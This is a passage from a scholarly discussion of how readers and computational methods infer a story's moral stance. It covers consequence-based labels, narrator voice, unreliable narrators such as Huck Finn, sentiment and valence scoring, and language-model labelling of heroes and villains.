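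The researchers next ran an ablation, training a new BERT classifier on these labels with different parts of the context each time to see which mattered. Separately, nine graduate students judged 50 randomly chosen actions with their context, and the researchers compared the majority's answers with the original classifier's. Only the right-hand column of the table compares a classifier with people, since the other shows how well the new classifier reproduced the original's labels.

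| Input | New classifier's match with the CharMoral labels (per cent) | Original classifier's match with the students (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | 69.2 | 64 |
| Action and situation | 70.8 | 60 |
| Action and intention | 70.9 | 70 |
| Action, situation and intention | 72.5 | 60 |
| Action and consequence | 92.9 | 76 |
| Action, situation and consequence | 93.3 | 76 |
| Action, intention and consequence | 93.9 | 72 |
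| Action and full context | 94.7 | 92 |

Giving the new classifier the situation and the intention improved its match with the labels by about 3 percentage points, while giving it the consequence improved the match by almost 24. Together with the shortcut in *Moral Stories*, this makes it likely that the CharMoral labels partly reflect how things turned out, though Bae and colleagues did not test this. A direct test would keep each action the same, replace a happy consequence with an unhappy one, and count how often the label changed.

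Another, more innocent explanation is that consequences are often morally relevant, so a sensible judge would use them. In one of the films, an ape called Maurice tells three people to run. The classifier labelled this immoral when given only the action, but moral when the description added that he was trying to keep them safe and that they might survive as a result. The change was reasonable, and the students also thought the action moral.

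The human check supports this kinder reading to some extent. With the full context, the original classifier matched the students' majority on 46 of the 50 items (92 per cent), compared with 76 per cent when it had only the action and the consequence. So it was apparently using the situation and the intention as well, at least when it had the full context. But with only 50 items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81 to 97 per cent. The students agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.55). They had also read the consequences, so a happy ending could have swayed them in the same way as the classifier. And they were judging the acts for themselves, so their verdicts may differ from the film's.

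Another result casts some doubt on the 92 per cent. When Bae and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge actions with full context and no examples, it matched the CharMoral labels only 66.7 per cent of the time, and three worked examples raised this to just 68.4 per cent. They treat this as reasonable performance by GPT-4o, but it could equally be evidence against the labels. In the check on 50 items, GPT-4 read the original passages and matched the students 86 per cent of the time. Since the labels matched the students on 92 per cent of those items, GPT-4 and the labels must have agreed on at least 78 per cent. The larger test used a different model and gave it extracted context instead of the passage, so the comparison is loose, but the 50 items may have been easier than most of the collection.

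An example from *Harry Potter and the Deathly Hallows* shows what may be going wrong. Harry and his friends break into a bank vault to take a Horcrux, an object containing part of the wizard Voldemort's soul, which they must destroy to defeat him. Harry first persuades a goblin to help with the break-in. GPT-4o found no consequence for this action, and the classifier labelled it moral. Harry then takes the Horcrux and escapes. For this action, GPT-4o gave the consequence that he has a vision of Voldemort learning of the theft, and the classifier labelled it immoral. The film can hardly approve of planning the raid and disapprove of carrying it out. The ominous consequence could explain the change of label, but so could the word "stolen", which appears in the same sentence.

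Some of the extracted consequences were predictions or hopes rather than events in the story. The one for Maurice is that his warning "may lead to the group avoiding danger". The teacher Lupin has Harry practise against a Boggart, a creature that takes the shape of whatever a person fears. The consequence extracted for Lupin is what he hopes Harry will learn. In these cases the classifier was assessing a likely or intended result, which is closer to assessing the character's motive.

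If the labels do follow outcomes, that also affects what Bae and colleagues conclude about films. They call a character "morally dynamic" if the classifier's label for him switches between moral and immoral in at least half of the steps from one segment to the next. Films rated 9 or above on IMDb had 3.57 such characters on average, against 1.25 for films rated below 4, and they suggest that moral change makes a story more engaging. But a hero whose plans alternately succeed and fail could produce the same switches without changing morally, and viewers may just like plots with reversals. The groups are also small, with seven films rated 9 or above and four rated below 4.

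### Rewarded honesty and punished lies

Children's writers also rely on consequences, hoping that a story in which a lie is punished will discourage lying. Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014), in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, tested whether this works. They asked 268 Canadian children aged three to seven to guess what a hidden toy was from its sound. The experimenter told each child not to peek, then left the room for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 of the children peeked. When she came back, she read the children a story before asking whether they had peeked.

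Some children heard "Pinocchio", in which a lie makes the puppet's nose grow, and others heard "The Boy Who Cried Wolf". A third group heard the legend of George Washington, who admits to cutting down his father's cherry tree and earns praise for telling the truth. A control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying. Only the Washington story significantly reduced lying. The odds that a child who had peeked would lie about it were about a third of those in the control group, and the researchers put the fall in lying at about 18 per cent.

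All three stories about lying disapprove of it, so their effects on behaviour must depend on something else. Lee and colleagues suspected that it was whether the story rewards honesty or punishes dishonesty. They read another 60 children a new version in which George denies cutting down the tree, and his father finds out, takes away his axe and tells him how disappointed he is. Children who heard this version did not lie significantly more or less than the control group. The researchers conclude that stressing the benefits of honesty may work better than stressing the bad consequences of lying.

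The new ending changed George's behavior as well as the consequence. He tells the truth in the original and lies in the altered version, so the change removed both the example of a boy owning up and the reward. A story in which George confesses and is punished anyway would have separated their effects. The researchers also compared each Washington story with the control, not with the other version. Finding a significant difference from the control for only one version does not establish that the two versions differ from each other.

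The stories also weren't the only influence on the children. Before asking about the toy, the experimenter asked the child whether it was all right to tell lies, then told the child to be like George Washington, or not to be like Pinocchio or the shepherd boy, depending on the story. All this happened within minutes of the test, so the study can't show whether the effect lasted.

For someone trying to learn values from stories, the experiment is mainly a reason not to judge a story's stance by its effect on an audience, because by that test "Pinocchio" would appear neutral about lying.

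### Tragedy, luck and the censor

In a tragedy, a character can do the right thing and be destroyed. In Shakespeare's *King Lear*, Cordelia refuses to flatter her father to gain a share of his kingdom, and she is later hanged in prison. In 1681 Nahum Tate rewrote the play so that she survives and marries, and English theatres performed his version in place of Shakespeare's for about a century and a half. Audiences could admire Cordelia's refusal in both versions, so the new ending did not turn a disapproved act into an approved one.

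Aristotle's *Poetics* recommends a tragic hero who falls through some error rather than wickedness. A program that treated every downfall as a punishment would therefore mistake such a hero for a wicked one. In a collection of stories about martyrs, a terrible end would be evidence that the text approved of what the character did. The authorities kill the saint to punish her for her faith, but the story offers her willingness to die as proof that the faith was worth having.

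Luck causes a different problem, because what happens to a character is evidence of how the author judges an act only to the extent that the story connects the two. If a thief dies in an earthquake, the author may be punishing the theft, or the death may be unrelated to it. Some stories state the connection, as when a preacher calls the earthquake a judgment, but then the reader has to decide whether the author agrees with the preacher.

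Someone other than the storyteller may also dictate the ending. Hollywood studios adopted the Motion Picture Production Code, or Hays Code, in 1930, enforced it strictly from 1934 and abandoned it in 1968. Under the code, films could not put the audience's sympathy on the side of crime, and in practice criminals had to be punished. William March's novel *The Bad Seed* ends with a murderous little girl alive and unsuspected, but in the 1956 film lightning kills her. Hitchcock's *Rebecca* (1940) met the same requirement by turning a killing into an accident. In Daphne du Maurier's novel, Maxim de Winter shoots his wife and gets away with it, but in the film she dies when she falls and hits her head during a quarrel.

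Where censors applied such a rule without exception, crimes would be punished as often in films sympathetic to them as in films that condemned them. The likelihood ratio of the punishment would be 1, so the ending would be no evidence of the film-makers' own stance. It would still be evidence of what the censors, and the religious groups that had pressed for the Code, wanted audiences to believe about crime. A label for authorial endorsement would wrongly attribute the values of this part of the community to the film.

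### What comes of Huck's decision

Huck's decision to tear up the letter is hard for this method to handle at nearly every step. The first consequences are his own feelings, which are misleading because he feels relieved after writing the letter and expects to go to hell for tearing it up. A classifier that relied on the sentiment of the next few sentences would probably label the letter as approved and its destruction as condemned.

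Later events make the answer less clear. Huck reaches the Phelps farm, where his friend Tom Sawyer turns Jim's rescue into an elaborate game. Tom is shot in the leg during the escape, and Jim gives up his chance of freedom so that a doctor can treat Tom. Jim's captors bring him back with his hands tied behind him. If these events are consequences of Huck's choice, they are bad for Jim, painful for Tom and mostly harmless to Huck, so the answer depends on whose fortunes count.

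Huckleberry Finn ends happily. Jim is free, and Huck learns that his money is safe and his violent father is dead. Someone who looked only at the last chapter would conclude that the novel approves of Huck's decision to help Jim escape, and most critics would agree. But Jim is free because Miss Watson died two months earlier and released him in her will. She was probably dead before Huck wrote to tell her where Jim was, and the will would have freed Jim even if Huck had sent the letter.

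## What the narrator says, and whether it is the narrator speaking

A narrator can call an act cruel or kind instead of leaving the judgment to the story's ending. The narrator stance is the evaluation of characters and acts that a narrator expresses in his or her own words. To use it as a cue, a reader first has to work out whose opinion a passage gives (a character's, the narrator's or perhaps the author's) and then decide whether that opinion is favourable. The order matters because praise for an act is evidence of approval when it comes from a trustworthy narrator, but may be evidence of the opposite when it comes from the fool of the story.

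### Words that express a verdict

Linguists use the term "stance expression" for wording that conveys a speaker's attitude. *Stance in fiction* (Landert, 2017) describes several kinds. Evaluative expressions rate something on a scale from good to bad ("wrong", "beautiful"), affective ones express a feeling ("sadly", "I hate"), and epistemic ones show how certain the speaker is ("possibly", "I am sure"). Evaluative expressions are the most direct evidence of approval or disapproval.

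Landert cites a comparison of large text collections by Biber and colleagues (1999), who found stance expressions more often in fiction than in news or academic writing, though less often than in conversation. They attribute this partly to dialogue and to passages that give characters' private thoughts. A program that collects every evaluative word in a novel will therefore collect many opinions that the narrator does not hold.

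In one of Landert's examples, from Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma tells her friend Harriet that Mr Martin, a farmer Harriet likes, is "a very inferior creature" with an awkward look and an uncouth voice. But the narrator has already warned readers that Emma tends to think a little too well of herself, so they are likely to doubt her. A count of negative words would classify the passage as criticism of Mr Martin, when it actually reflects badly on Emma.

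Narrators also differ in how openly they judge the characters. Austen's narrator comments openly on them, and George Eliot's even scolds readers for judging them too harshly. Hemingway's narrators usually report what people did without commenting on it. In "The Short Happy Life of Francis Macomber", servants carry Macomber to his tent "in triumph", and the narrator gives no sign of sharing their opinion of him. The story goes on to show that he is a coward. A text can still have a stance when its narrator offers no judgment, but readers have to look for it elsewhere in the text.

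When a character tells his own story, "I" can refer to both his younger self and the narrator he has become, and their opinions may differ. In *Great Expectations*, the young Pip is ashamed of his brother-in-law Joe. The older Pip, who narrates, calls Joe a "dear good fellow" and regrets the shame. A reader who attributed all of Pip's attitudes to the narrator would conclude that the novel presents Joe as both contemptible and admirable.

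### A character's opinion in the narrator's grammar

Quotation marks usually show where a character is speaking, although researchers still build tests for programs that find quoted speech, such as *NightmareDiscourseBench* (2026). Free indirect discourse is harder. In this technique, a narrator gives a character's thoughts in the character's own terms but keeps the grammar of narration, usually the third person and the past tense, and leaves out "she thought". Here is an invented example:

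> Clara read her brother's statement to the police twice. So he had really done it. He had gone crawling to strangers, after all the family had given him. A decent man would have burned the accounts and kept quiet. Tomorrow she would change the locks.

Suppose earlier chapters show the family firm cheating pensioners out of their savings. If the sentence about the decent man gives the narrator's opinion, the story seems to condemn the brother for reporting a fraud. If it gives Clara's opinion, the story depicts a woman whose loyalty to her family has warped her judgment, and the earlier chapters suggest that the story approves of what her brother did.

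| Form | Sentence | Whose opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct thought | "A decent man would have kept quiet," Clara thought. | Clara's |
| Indirect thought | Clara thought that a decent man would have kept quiet. | Clara's |
| Free indirect discourse | A decent man would have kept quiet. | Clara's |
| Narrator's comment | A decent man would have kept quiet. | The narrator's |

A reader has to use the neighbouring sentences to choose between the last two rows, because the sentence itself fits both. "So he had really done it" sounds like someone taking in bad news. "Tomorrow" means the day after Clara reads the statement, whereas a narrator looking back would normally write "the next day". A classifier that judges one sentence at a time, like the one trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, would miss both clues.

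Even occasional mistakes about who is speaking can make a narrator's condemnation a much weaker sign that the text disapproves of an act. In a hypothetical collection of 100 acts that the texts disapprove of and 100 that they approve of, the narrators condemn 40 of the disapproved acts and 4 of the approved ones, a ratio of 10 to 1. Characters condemn another 40 acts in each group, so their condemnations don't distinguish the two groups. If a program mistakes a quarter of the characters' condemnations for the narrator's, it will count 50 disapproved acts and 14 approved ones as condemned by the narrator, and the ratio will drop to about 3.6 to 1.

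### Readers who hear different speakers

In *Modelling Speaker Attribution in Narrative Texts With Biased and Bias-Adjustable Neural Networks*, Dönicke, Varachkina and colleagues (2022) measured how far trained readers agree about who is speaking. They took the openings of ten works of German fiction from between 1650 and 1950 and looked for reflective passages, where the plot pauses while somebody comments on events or generalizes about life. One such passage, from Wieland's *Geschichte des Agathon*, claims that language ceases when souls communicate directly. This could describe what the characters are feeling or express Wieland's own view of human beings.

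After the researchers had settled on 1,712 reflective passages, six students of German literature with months of annotation practice labelled each clause as coming from a character, the narrator, the author, or more than one of these. The instructions explained how to record an interpretation but deliberately not how to reach one. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.50 to 0.90, with thirteen of the fifteen pairs between 0.56 and 0.73. Readers with similar training agreed far more than chance would predict, but they still differed often enough to matter to anyone who must identify the speaker before judging the stance.

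The annotators also answered 94 questions about their reading habits and beliefs. Use of the "author" label was strongly correlated with answers to thirteen of the questions, compared with eight for "character" and four for "narrator". The highest correlation (0.89) was with trying to identify an author's distinctive themes, which makes sense. But the second highest (0.83) was with forgetting the time while reading, and the researchers could think of no straightforward connection. With 94 questions and only six people, some high correlations will appear by chance. When the researchers left out one annotator with unusual answers, only three of the ten strongest correlations stayed in the top ten. The study gives good evidence that readers disagree about who is speaking, but much weaker evidence about why they disagree.

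Dönicke and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the labels. It matched the annotators' labels 88 per cent of the time when it was told which annotator to imitate, 84 per cent when it wasn't, and 81 per cent on average for annotators it had not seen in training. Always giving the same answer would have scored 65 per cent. The researchers chose not to establish a correct answer for each clause, so these figures measure how well the classifier imitates readers, not how often it identifies the true speaker.

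A psychology experiment suggests that readers may be too quick to attribute a narrator's views to the author. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) gave American students a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked them to estimate the writer's real attitude, on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for). Students who believed the writers had chosen their side gave average estimates of about 60 for the favourable essay and 17 for the hostile one. Other students learned that an instructor had assigned the side, which made the essay poor evidence of the writer's beliefs. Their averages were still about 44 and 23, a gap about half as large.

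A novelist writing a villain's speech is much like a student assigned a side to argue, so readers may credit the novelist with some of the villain's opinions. The comparison is imperfect because a political essay has no plot or narrator to signal distance, and the students who read the essays were judging a real person rather than an implied author. Their estimates may also have been partly reasonable, since people probably argue better for views they hold. But an annotator who knows that a character is speaking could still mistake the character's opinions for the novelist's.

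### Point of view in Stephen King

Language models can now do some of this work without training examples. In *Says Who?*, Hicke, Bizzoni and colleagues (2025) tested them on focalization, narrative theory's term for whose knowledge or perception limits what the reader learns. Focalization is internal when the narration keeps to what one character knows and perceives, external when it keeps to what an outside observer could notice, and zero when an all-knowing narrator can tell everything.

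The test used 256 paragraphs from sixteen Stephen King novels. Three annotators labelled each paragraph independently, then settled disagreements through discussion or an adjudicator. Their initial agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.55 on the first batch and 0.65 on the second. The table gives F1 scores, which reach 100 only if a program finds every paragraph of a type and labels no others as that type. The word-count program was trained on 300 other paragraphs, while the two language models were given only the definitions.

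| F1 score | Internal | External | Zero | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count program | 81.2 | 62.9 | 0 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 86.3 | 73.9 | 13.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 84.8 | 36.2 | 84.8 |

GPT-4o's overall score is good for a task on which trained readers often disagree, and its labels hardly changed when the researchers ran it again. However, it did poorly on paragraphs with an all-knowing narrator, scoring 36.2. This is a problem for anyone studying narrator stance, because all-knowing narrators are the most likely to pass judgment on everyone. Such paragraphs are rare in King, so the score probably rests on few cases, and models newer than GPT-4o may do better.

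Focalization is also a different question from whose opinion a passage gives. The instructions eventually counted all quoted speech as external, so a paragraph in which one character calls another a coward could get the label for outside observation. The annotators had trouble with free indirect discourse too. In *Wizard and Glass*, for instance, a character's scorn for three "In-World brats" appears as plain narration. They agreed to call such passages internal. That rule makes the labels consistent, but it leaves open whether the narrator shares the scorn. (Point of view can also change the verdict a model gives on an act, which is a separate problem.)

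### Attitudes in the choice of verb

A narrator who avoids words like "wicked" can still imply a judgment through the choice of verbs. *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) presents a method for identifying these implied judgments. For example, writing that one person "violated" another suggests that the writer blames the first and sympathizes with the second. It also suggests that the second person had something worth protecting, was harmed and is upset. A connotation frame records nine such implications for a verb, including the writer's attitude to the agent (roughly, the subject) and to the theme (roughly, the object), and marks each as positive, neutral or negative.

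Crowd workers rated 1,000 verbs common in the *New York Times*. Each verb received fifteen ratings, spread over five simple sentences. Agreement was low on average, with an alpha of 0.25, although workers seldom chose opposite answers. A program then predicted the frames of verbs it had not seen in training, with an average accuracy of 68.3 per cent across the nine implications. On the development data, it predicted the writer's attitude to the agent, which matters most for judging an act, with 61.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 49.8 per cent for always giving the most common answer.

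Later researchers applied connotation frames to several kinds of narrative. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) used them on online #MeToo stories. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) collected new ratings in English, Spanish and Russian. Its annotators saw verbs in real newspaper contexts instead of the bare patterns, such as "X rescues Y", used in the earlier work. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) applied the method to Wikipedia's accounts of wars. It also describes a study of film scripts by Sap and colleagues (2017), who found that female characters often had less power and agency than male ones.

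These studies look for patterns across many sentences, where errors about single verbs can partly cancel out. Inferring whether a story approves of one particular act is harder with this method. In Rashkin and colleagues' ratings, only 7.9 per cent of verbs carried a negative attitude to the agent and 47.1 per cent a positive one, so the method will rarely register disapproval. A narrator can describe even a theft with the verb "took". In a newspaper article, the "writer" in a connotation frame is usually the reporter, but in a novel the verb may express a character's attitude, as "crawling" expresses Clara's contempt for her brother.

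### When readers cannot agree that there is a judgment

Implied judgments are not easy to find even when there is no narrator. Allein, Truşcă and Moens (2023), in *Interpretation modeling*, studied sentences from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions, often on divisive topics, and invite others to argue. From 6,820 sentences, crowd workers picked out 2,018 in which the author seemed to imply something about another person's character, for example that he was greedy or loyal. About five workers then read each of these sentences and recorded any judgments they found. They all agreed that the author had passed at least one judgment in only 291 sentences (14.42 per cent). When they found a judgment of someone, they agreed only weakly on whether it was good or bad (an alpha of 0.354).

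The 14.42 per cent looks worse than it is, because it required all five readers to agree. If each reader independently had a 68 per cent chance of noticing a judgment, all five would notice one in only about 15 per cent of sentences. So a typical reader may well have found a judgment in most of them. But earlier readers had already selected these sentences for implying a judgment, and a random sample would probably contain far fewer clear cases.

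The figure is not an estimate for fiction. The forum's users were speaking for themselves, and the workers saw only one sentence and the post's title. A reader of a novel has the whole book, which should help, but also has to allow for a narrator and characters who may not speak for the author. The workers were also looking for judgments of people's character, which may be easier or harder to spot than judgments of acts.

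The problem of judging isolated sentences does carry over. One author wrote that many people in the comments believed women were pickier than men about appearance. A worker took this to mean that the author believed the opposite. That may be right, since people often report an opinion in order to reject it, but the sentence alone isn't enough to tell. Someone labelling Clara's sentence about the decent man without the rest of her story would have the same problem.

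### Verdicts that readers refuse

Readers sometimes reject what a narrator says even when it is clear that the narrator is speaking and what the narrator thinks. They normally accept a narrator's word about the world of the story. If the narrator mentions a dragon on the roof, then there is one in the story. They accept moral claims less readily. The philosopher Kendall Walton, in *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality* (1994), imagined a story whose narrator states that a woman did right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Most readers will not accept this as true even within the story, and will look for another explanation, such as that the narrator has repulsive views. Philosophers call this reluctance imaginative resistance.

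Philosophers disagree about why readers resist some of the moral claims in fiction. Walton considered the possibility that readers cannot make sense of a world where different things make an act right than in ours. Tamar Gendler, in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000), argued that readers are unwilling rather than unable, because they suspect the author of asking them to take the same view of the real world. If Gendler is right, resistance is weak evidence that the author endorses the claim, since readers resist when they think the author means it seriously. If readers are unable, they might resist just as much when the author is obviously joking.

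An annotator who cannot accept a narrator's verdict may decide that the narrator is deluded and label the text as disapproving. That reading is correct for Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, whose narrator recommends eating the children of the poor. But some communities have approved of things that modern readers find monstrous, and their storytellers meant what they said. Treating such a story as ironic replaces the text's stance with the annotator's own. An annotator must be able to record that a story approves of an act without agreeing that the act was right.

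### Huck as a narrator

This method gives the wrong answer for chapter 31 of *Huckleberry Finn*, even though both steps are easy to carry out correctly. Huck tells the story himself, so the narrator is certainly speaking, and he condemns his decision to help Jim with words such as "wickedness". Most critics, however, think the novel approves of the decision. The method fails here because it treats the narrator's stance as the text's.

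An obvious remedy is to detect narrators who cannot be trusted. Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, had annotators with training in English literature label 817 short first-person texts, including extracts from fiction, blog posts and hotel reviews. The annotators looked for three kinds of sign:

- verbal habits that suggest uncertainty, such as "it's hard to remember";
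- a conflicting view from another character, or an unreliable past self whose outlook the narrator still shares;
- resemblance to a stock type of unreliable narrator, such as a madman or a rogue.

The annotators agreed well, with kappas between 0.71 and 0.75, but Brei and colleagues found the task very challenging for the six language models they tested.

Huck resembles the naïf, a narrator too innocent to understand his surroundings. A reader who knows this has reason to be careful with what he says, but still has to work out which parts to discount. Huck is a good witness to events, and nobody doubts that he tore up the letter or that Jim let him sleep through his watch. Reversing all his moral judgments would also be a mistake. When the king and the duke pose as a dead man's brothers to steal an inheritance, Huck says it is enough to make a body "ashamed of the human race", and the novel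 plainly supports this judgment.

Separating the kinds of stance helps more. Huck's evaluative words condemn what he is doing, while the feeling in his memories of Jim supports it. He learned most of those words from Miss Watson and other adults in a slaveholding town, so a reader can treat "wickedness" as their opinion repeated by Huck, much as "crawling" was Clara's opinion repeated by the narrator. Reading the word this way takes knowledge of the whole book and of the society it describes, which a program reading one paragraph would not have. The author's own voice doesn't help either, because a notice at the front of the novel, issued "by order of the author", threatens to banish anyone who tries to find a moral in it.

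## Sentiment, shame and pride, and the roles of hero and villain

Even a narrator who never passes judgment can make one character lovable and another repellent. Character valence is how favourably a text portrays a character, on a scale from villain to hero. To use valence as evidence of approval, a reader or program must first estimate it from the text, then assume that the text approves of the actions of characters it portrays favourably. Computing researchers have mostly worked on the first step. Quixote, which rewarded an agent for behaving like the protagonist, relied on the second.

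### Emotional words around a name

The simplest way to estimate valence is to count the emotional words near a character's name. In *Sentiment Analysis for Words and Fiction Characters*, the psychologist Arthur Jacobs (2019) describes how Micha Elsner did this for novels such as *Pride and Prejudice*. Elsner's program counted emotional words only in paragraphs that featured a single character. This kept insults meant for Mr Collins out of Elizabeth Bennet's score, but it also excluded every paragraph in which two characters interact, including those that show a betrayal or a rescue.

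Jacobs's own tool, SentiArt, uses word vectors instead. A word vector is a long list of numbers that a program computes from the company a word keeps in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. SentiArt compares each word with seven positive labels, such as "happiness", and five negative ones, such as "fear":

valence of a word = average similarity to the positive labels − average similarity to the negative labels

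In an example with three positive and three negative labels, "agony" has an average similarity of 0.33 to the positive labels and 0.51 to the negative ones, so its valence is −0.18.

Ordinary word lists don't contain invented names, but any name in the training text gets a vector. Jacobs trained his vectors on the German translation of all seven Harry Potter novels, about 1.4 million words, so that he could score "Voldemort" like any other word. He reports good accuracy in sorting 100 of the characters into "good" and "bad". In a separate test of 120 passages that an earlier study had labelled happy, fearful or neutral, a classifier using SentiArt's scores made no mistakes, while the best F1 scores for two standard word-list programs were 0.74 and 0.70. That result shows how well SentiArt detects mood, but not whether it can identify who is to blame in a frightening passage, and Harry spends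 much of the series as close to fear and death as Voldemort does.

*Predicting the Morality of a Character Using Character-Centric Embeddings* (2023) uses vectors to represent characters' morality directly. Its experiments, on a morality-judgment task built from storybooks, suggest that models using these vectors can learn whether a character is moral. Storybooks are an easy test because many of them make a character's morality obvious, even to children.

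Jacobs also describes a method for measuring how one character feels about another. Eric Nalisnick and Henry Baird applied it to *Hamlet*, adding up the valence of the words in each speech and assuming that the speaker was addressing whoever had spoken just before. Plays suit this method because the script names every speaker. The result still reflects a character's opinion, or only his politeness, as when Hamlet is polite to courtiers he despises.

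Sentiment programs have improved since these studies. *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026) cites experiments in which language models with about 8 billion parameters or more did at least as well as conventional classifiers at ranking literary texts by sentiment. It still lists implicit and figurative language as a limitation of such methods.

### Blame and misfortune

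A perfect sentiment score would leave a more basic problem. Consider two invented sentences:

> The cruel nurse, Anna, beat the crying boy.
>
> The cruel boy beat Anna, the crying nurse.

The two sentences contain the same eight words. If a word list gives "cruel" −3, "crying" −2 and "beat" −1, a program that adds up the scores of the words near Anna's name will give her −6 both times. But the first sentence presents her as someone to blame, and the second as someone to pity. Negative words appear near both people who do harm and people who suffer it, so a low score shows only that something bad is happening near Anna.

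This doesn't matter if a researcher wants to measure fortune. *The Cinderella Complex* (2018) scores the happiness of the words in a window around a character's name to follow the ups and downs of men's and women's lives in films and books. Cinderella should score low while she is scrubbing floors, but that wouldn't mean the tale disapproves of her.

Moral dictionaries have a similar weakness. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (2022) uses one to score the sentences associated with each character. In that dictionary, "kill" has a 40 per cent chance of indicating a concern with care and harm, and an average sentiment of −0.69 when it does. The word gets the same scores whether a wolf kills a grandmother or a woodcutter kills the wolf.

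Grammar helps to some extent. Connotation frames record separate attitudes to the person who acts and the person acted upon, so they could distinguish the two sentences about Anna. They would work less well on "Anna beat the wolf until it let go of the boy", because she is again the one doing the beating.

A story can also use words of blame about innocent people. *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (2025), a scheme for labelling people in news stories, has an "innocent" label that covers victims of disasters and people who are blamed unjustly. To apply it, an annotator must already know whether the story presents the blame as deserved, which the sentiment score was supposed to show.

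*IRON-Meme* (2026), a set of labels for internet memes, records whether someone is "inferior" separately from whether they are positive or negative, which a single sentiment score combines. It labels victims "inferior" but positive, because they are oppressed and deserve sympathy, and villains "inferior" and negative.

### Asking a language model who the villain is

A researcher can give a language model the whole text and ask who plays which role, instead of adding up words. In *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3*, Stammbach, Antoniak and Ash (2022) asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, almost exactly that question, without giving it any worked examples. They tested it on 66 articles about fracking from a Colorado newspaper, in which earlier researchers had marked heroes, villains and victims. GPT-3 matched 63 per cent of the human labels, compared with 33 per cent for a program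 based on sentiment and word lists. It found 90 per cent of the victims, which was easy because the victim was usually the public, but only half of the heroes and 47 per cent of the villains.

The 63 per cent accuracy figure covers only the 57 roles that the human coders had found. GPT-3 named a hero, a villain and a victim for every article, giving 198 answers, and Stammbach and colleagues left out those with no human label to compare. Counting those as mistakes would lower accuracy to about 18 per cent. They acknowledge the problem and suggest letting the model answer "not applicable" or asking beforehand whether the role is present. In American presidential speeches, the model often gave all three roles to the same person or group because the passage mentioned nobody else.

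Their only test on fiction used Wikipedia summaries of eleven Disney films. The researchers judged the 33 answers themselves and considered none indefensible. Most are plainly right, such as Scar as the villain of *The Lion King*. For *101 Dalmatians*, GPT-3 named the dogs' owner, Roger, as the hero, though in the animated film the dogs rescue the puppies. GPT-3's training data also very likely included text about these films, so the test doesn't show that it could identify the villain of an unfamiliar story.

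Newer work still relies on news. *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (Das, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model to label groups as heroes, threats or victims in articles on immigration and gun control. Human checkers gave the model's output one point for each of five criteria, only one of which was whether the roles were right. The average was 4.0 for immigration and 4.73 for gun control. The roles were therefore right in at least 73 per cent of the gun-control cases, even if every lost point was for a wrong role. The immigration average sets no minimum, because losing one point per case could mean that the roles were wrong every time, though that is very unlikely.

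Das and colleagues define heroes as those who drive positive outcomes. A label based on that definition is not independent of the evidence from narrative consequences, because both depend partly on how events turn out.

The best evidence that models can recognize an unstated portrayal in fiction comes from *Show, Don't Tell* by Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues (2024). They had language models write 2,000 short stories whose characters showed high, neutral or low intellect, attractiveness and power through their actions alone, without words such as "clever" or "weak". They then asked another model, Google's Gemini, to infer those levels. It was most accurate when it read the whole story and answered directly. Making it list each character's traits first lowered accuracy, and making the lists one sentence at a time lowered it further.

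The experiment supports using context, but morality was not one of the three qualities it tested. The researchers think the method could extend to it. As with Goofus and Gallant, the answers were known in advance, because the model that wrote the stories had received them as instructions. Human novelists sometimes leave a character's standing open, and in those cases there is no correct answer to check against.

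The word "hero" can mean an admirable person or just the person whose efforts drive the plot. *Revisiting Northrop Frye's Four Myths Theory with Large Language Models* (2026) assigns roles such as hero and villain in 40 works, and defines them structurally, by what characters do in the story rather than how complex they are. In that sense, Humbert could be called the hero of *Lolita*. If a prompt doesn't specify which meaning to use, a model may use either.

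Correctly identifying the hero and the villain doesn't show which one a text emphasizes. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025) points out that two articles can both make climate activists the heroes and the government the villain, yet one may mostly praise the activists and the other mostly attack the government. Someone looking for acts a text approves of would learn more from the article that praises, because condemning a villain doesn't specify what the villain should have done instead.

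### What film characters are ashamed and proud of

All these methods assess characters without examining the step from character to act. Shame and pride are more specific, because people are usually ashamed or proud of something. Rai, Zaveri and colleagues (2025) used this in *Social Norms in Cinema* to collect social expectations from 5,435 films released after 1990, about half from Hollywood and half from Bollywood, the Hindi-language film industry. Their evidence is a social sanction, such as one character telling another to be ashamed, rather than the act that provoked it.

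The researchers searched English subtitles for forms of the words "shame" and "pride". They kept the two lines before and after each match, and one researcher removed stock phrases such as "what a shame" by hand. This left 6,630 passages about shame and 5,804 about pride. They gave GPT-4 two worked examples and had it identify who was ashamed or proud in each passage, that person's gender and the reason. If a father says he is proud of his son for getting a promotion, the reason is the promotion, and the researchers infer that people are expected to succeed at work. GPT-4 gave a reason for 10,445 passages.

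An Indian annotator checked 100 of the Bollywood results, and an American checked 100 from Hollywood. The reason was wrong in 11 of the Bollywood passages and unclear in 9, compared with 2 and 1 for Hollywood. The annotators saw GPT-4's answer while checking it, which makes agreement more likely. Each industry had only one annotator, so the check couldn't measure how far two people would agree. The higher error rate for Bollywood matters because Bollywood supplied most of the passages about shame.

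The researchers tried to detect shame in passages that don't name it, but gave up. In 200 passages without the keywords, GPT-4 detected shame 25 times, and both human annotators agreed with it in only 5 of those cases. One difficulty was telling shame from guilt. The collection therefore leaves out shame that is only implied, as when a character says nothing and looks at the floor.

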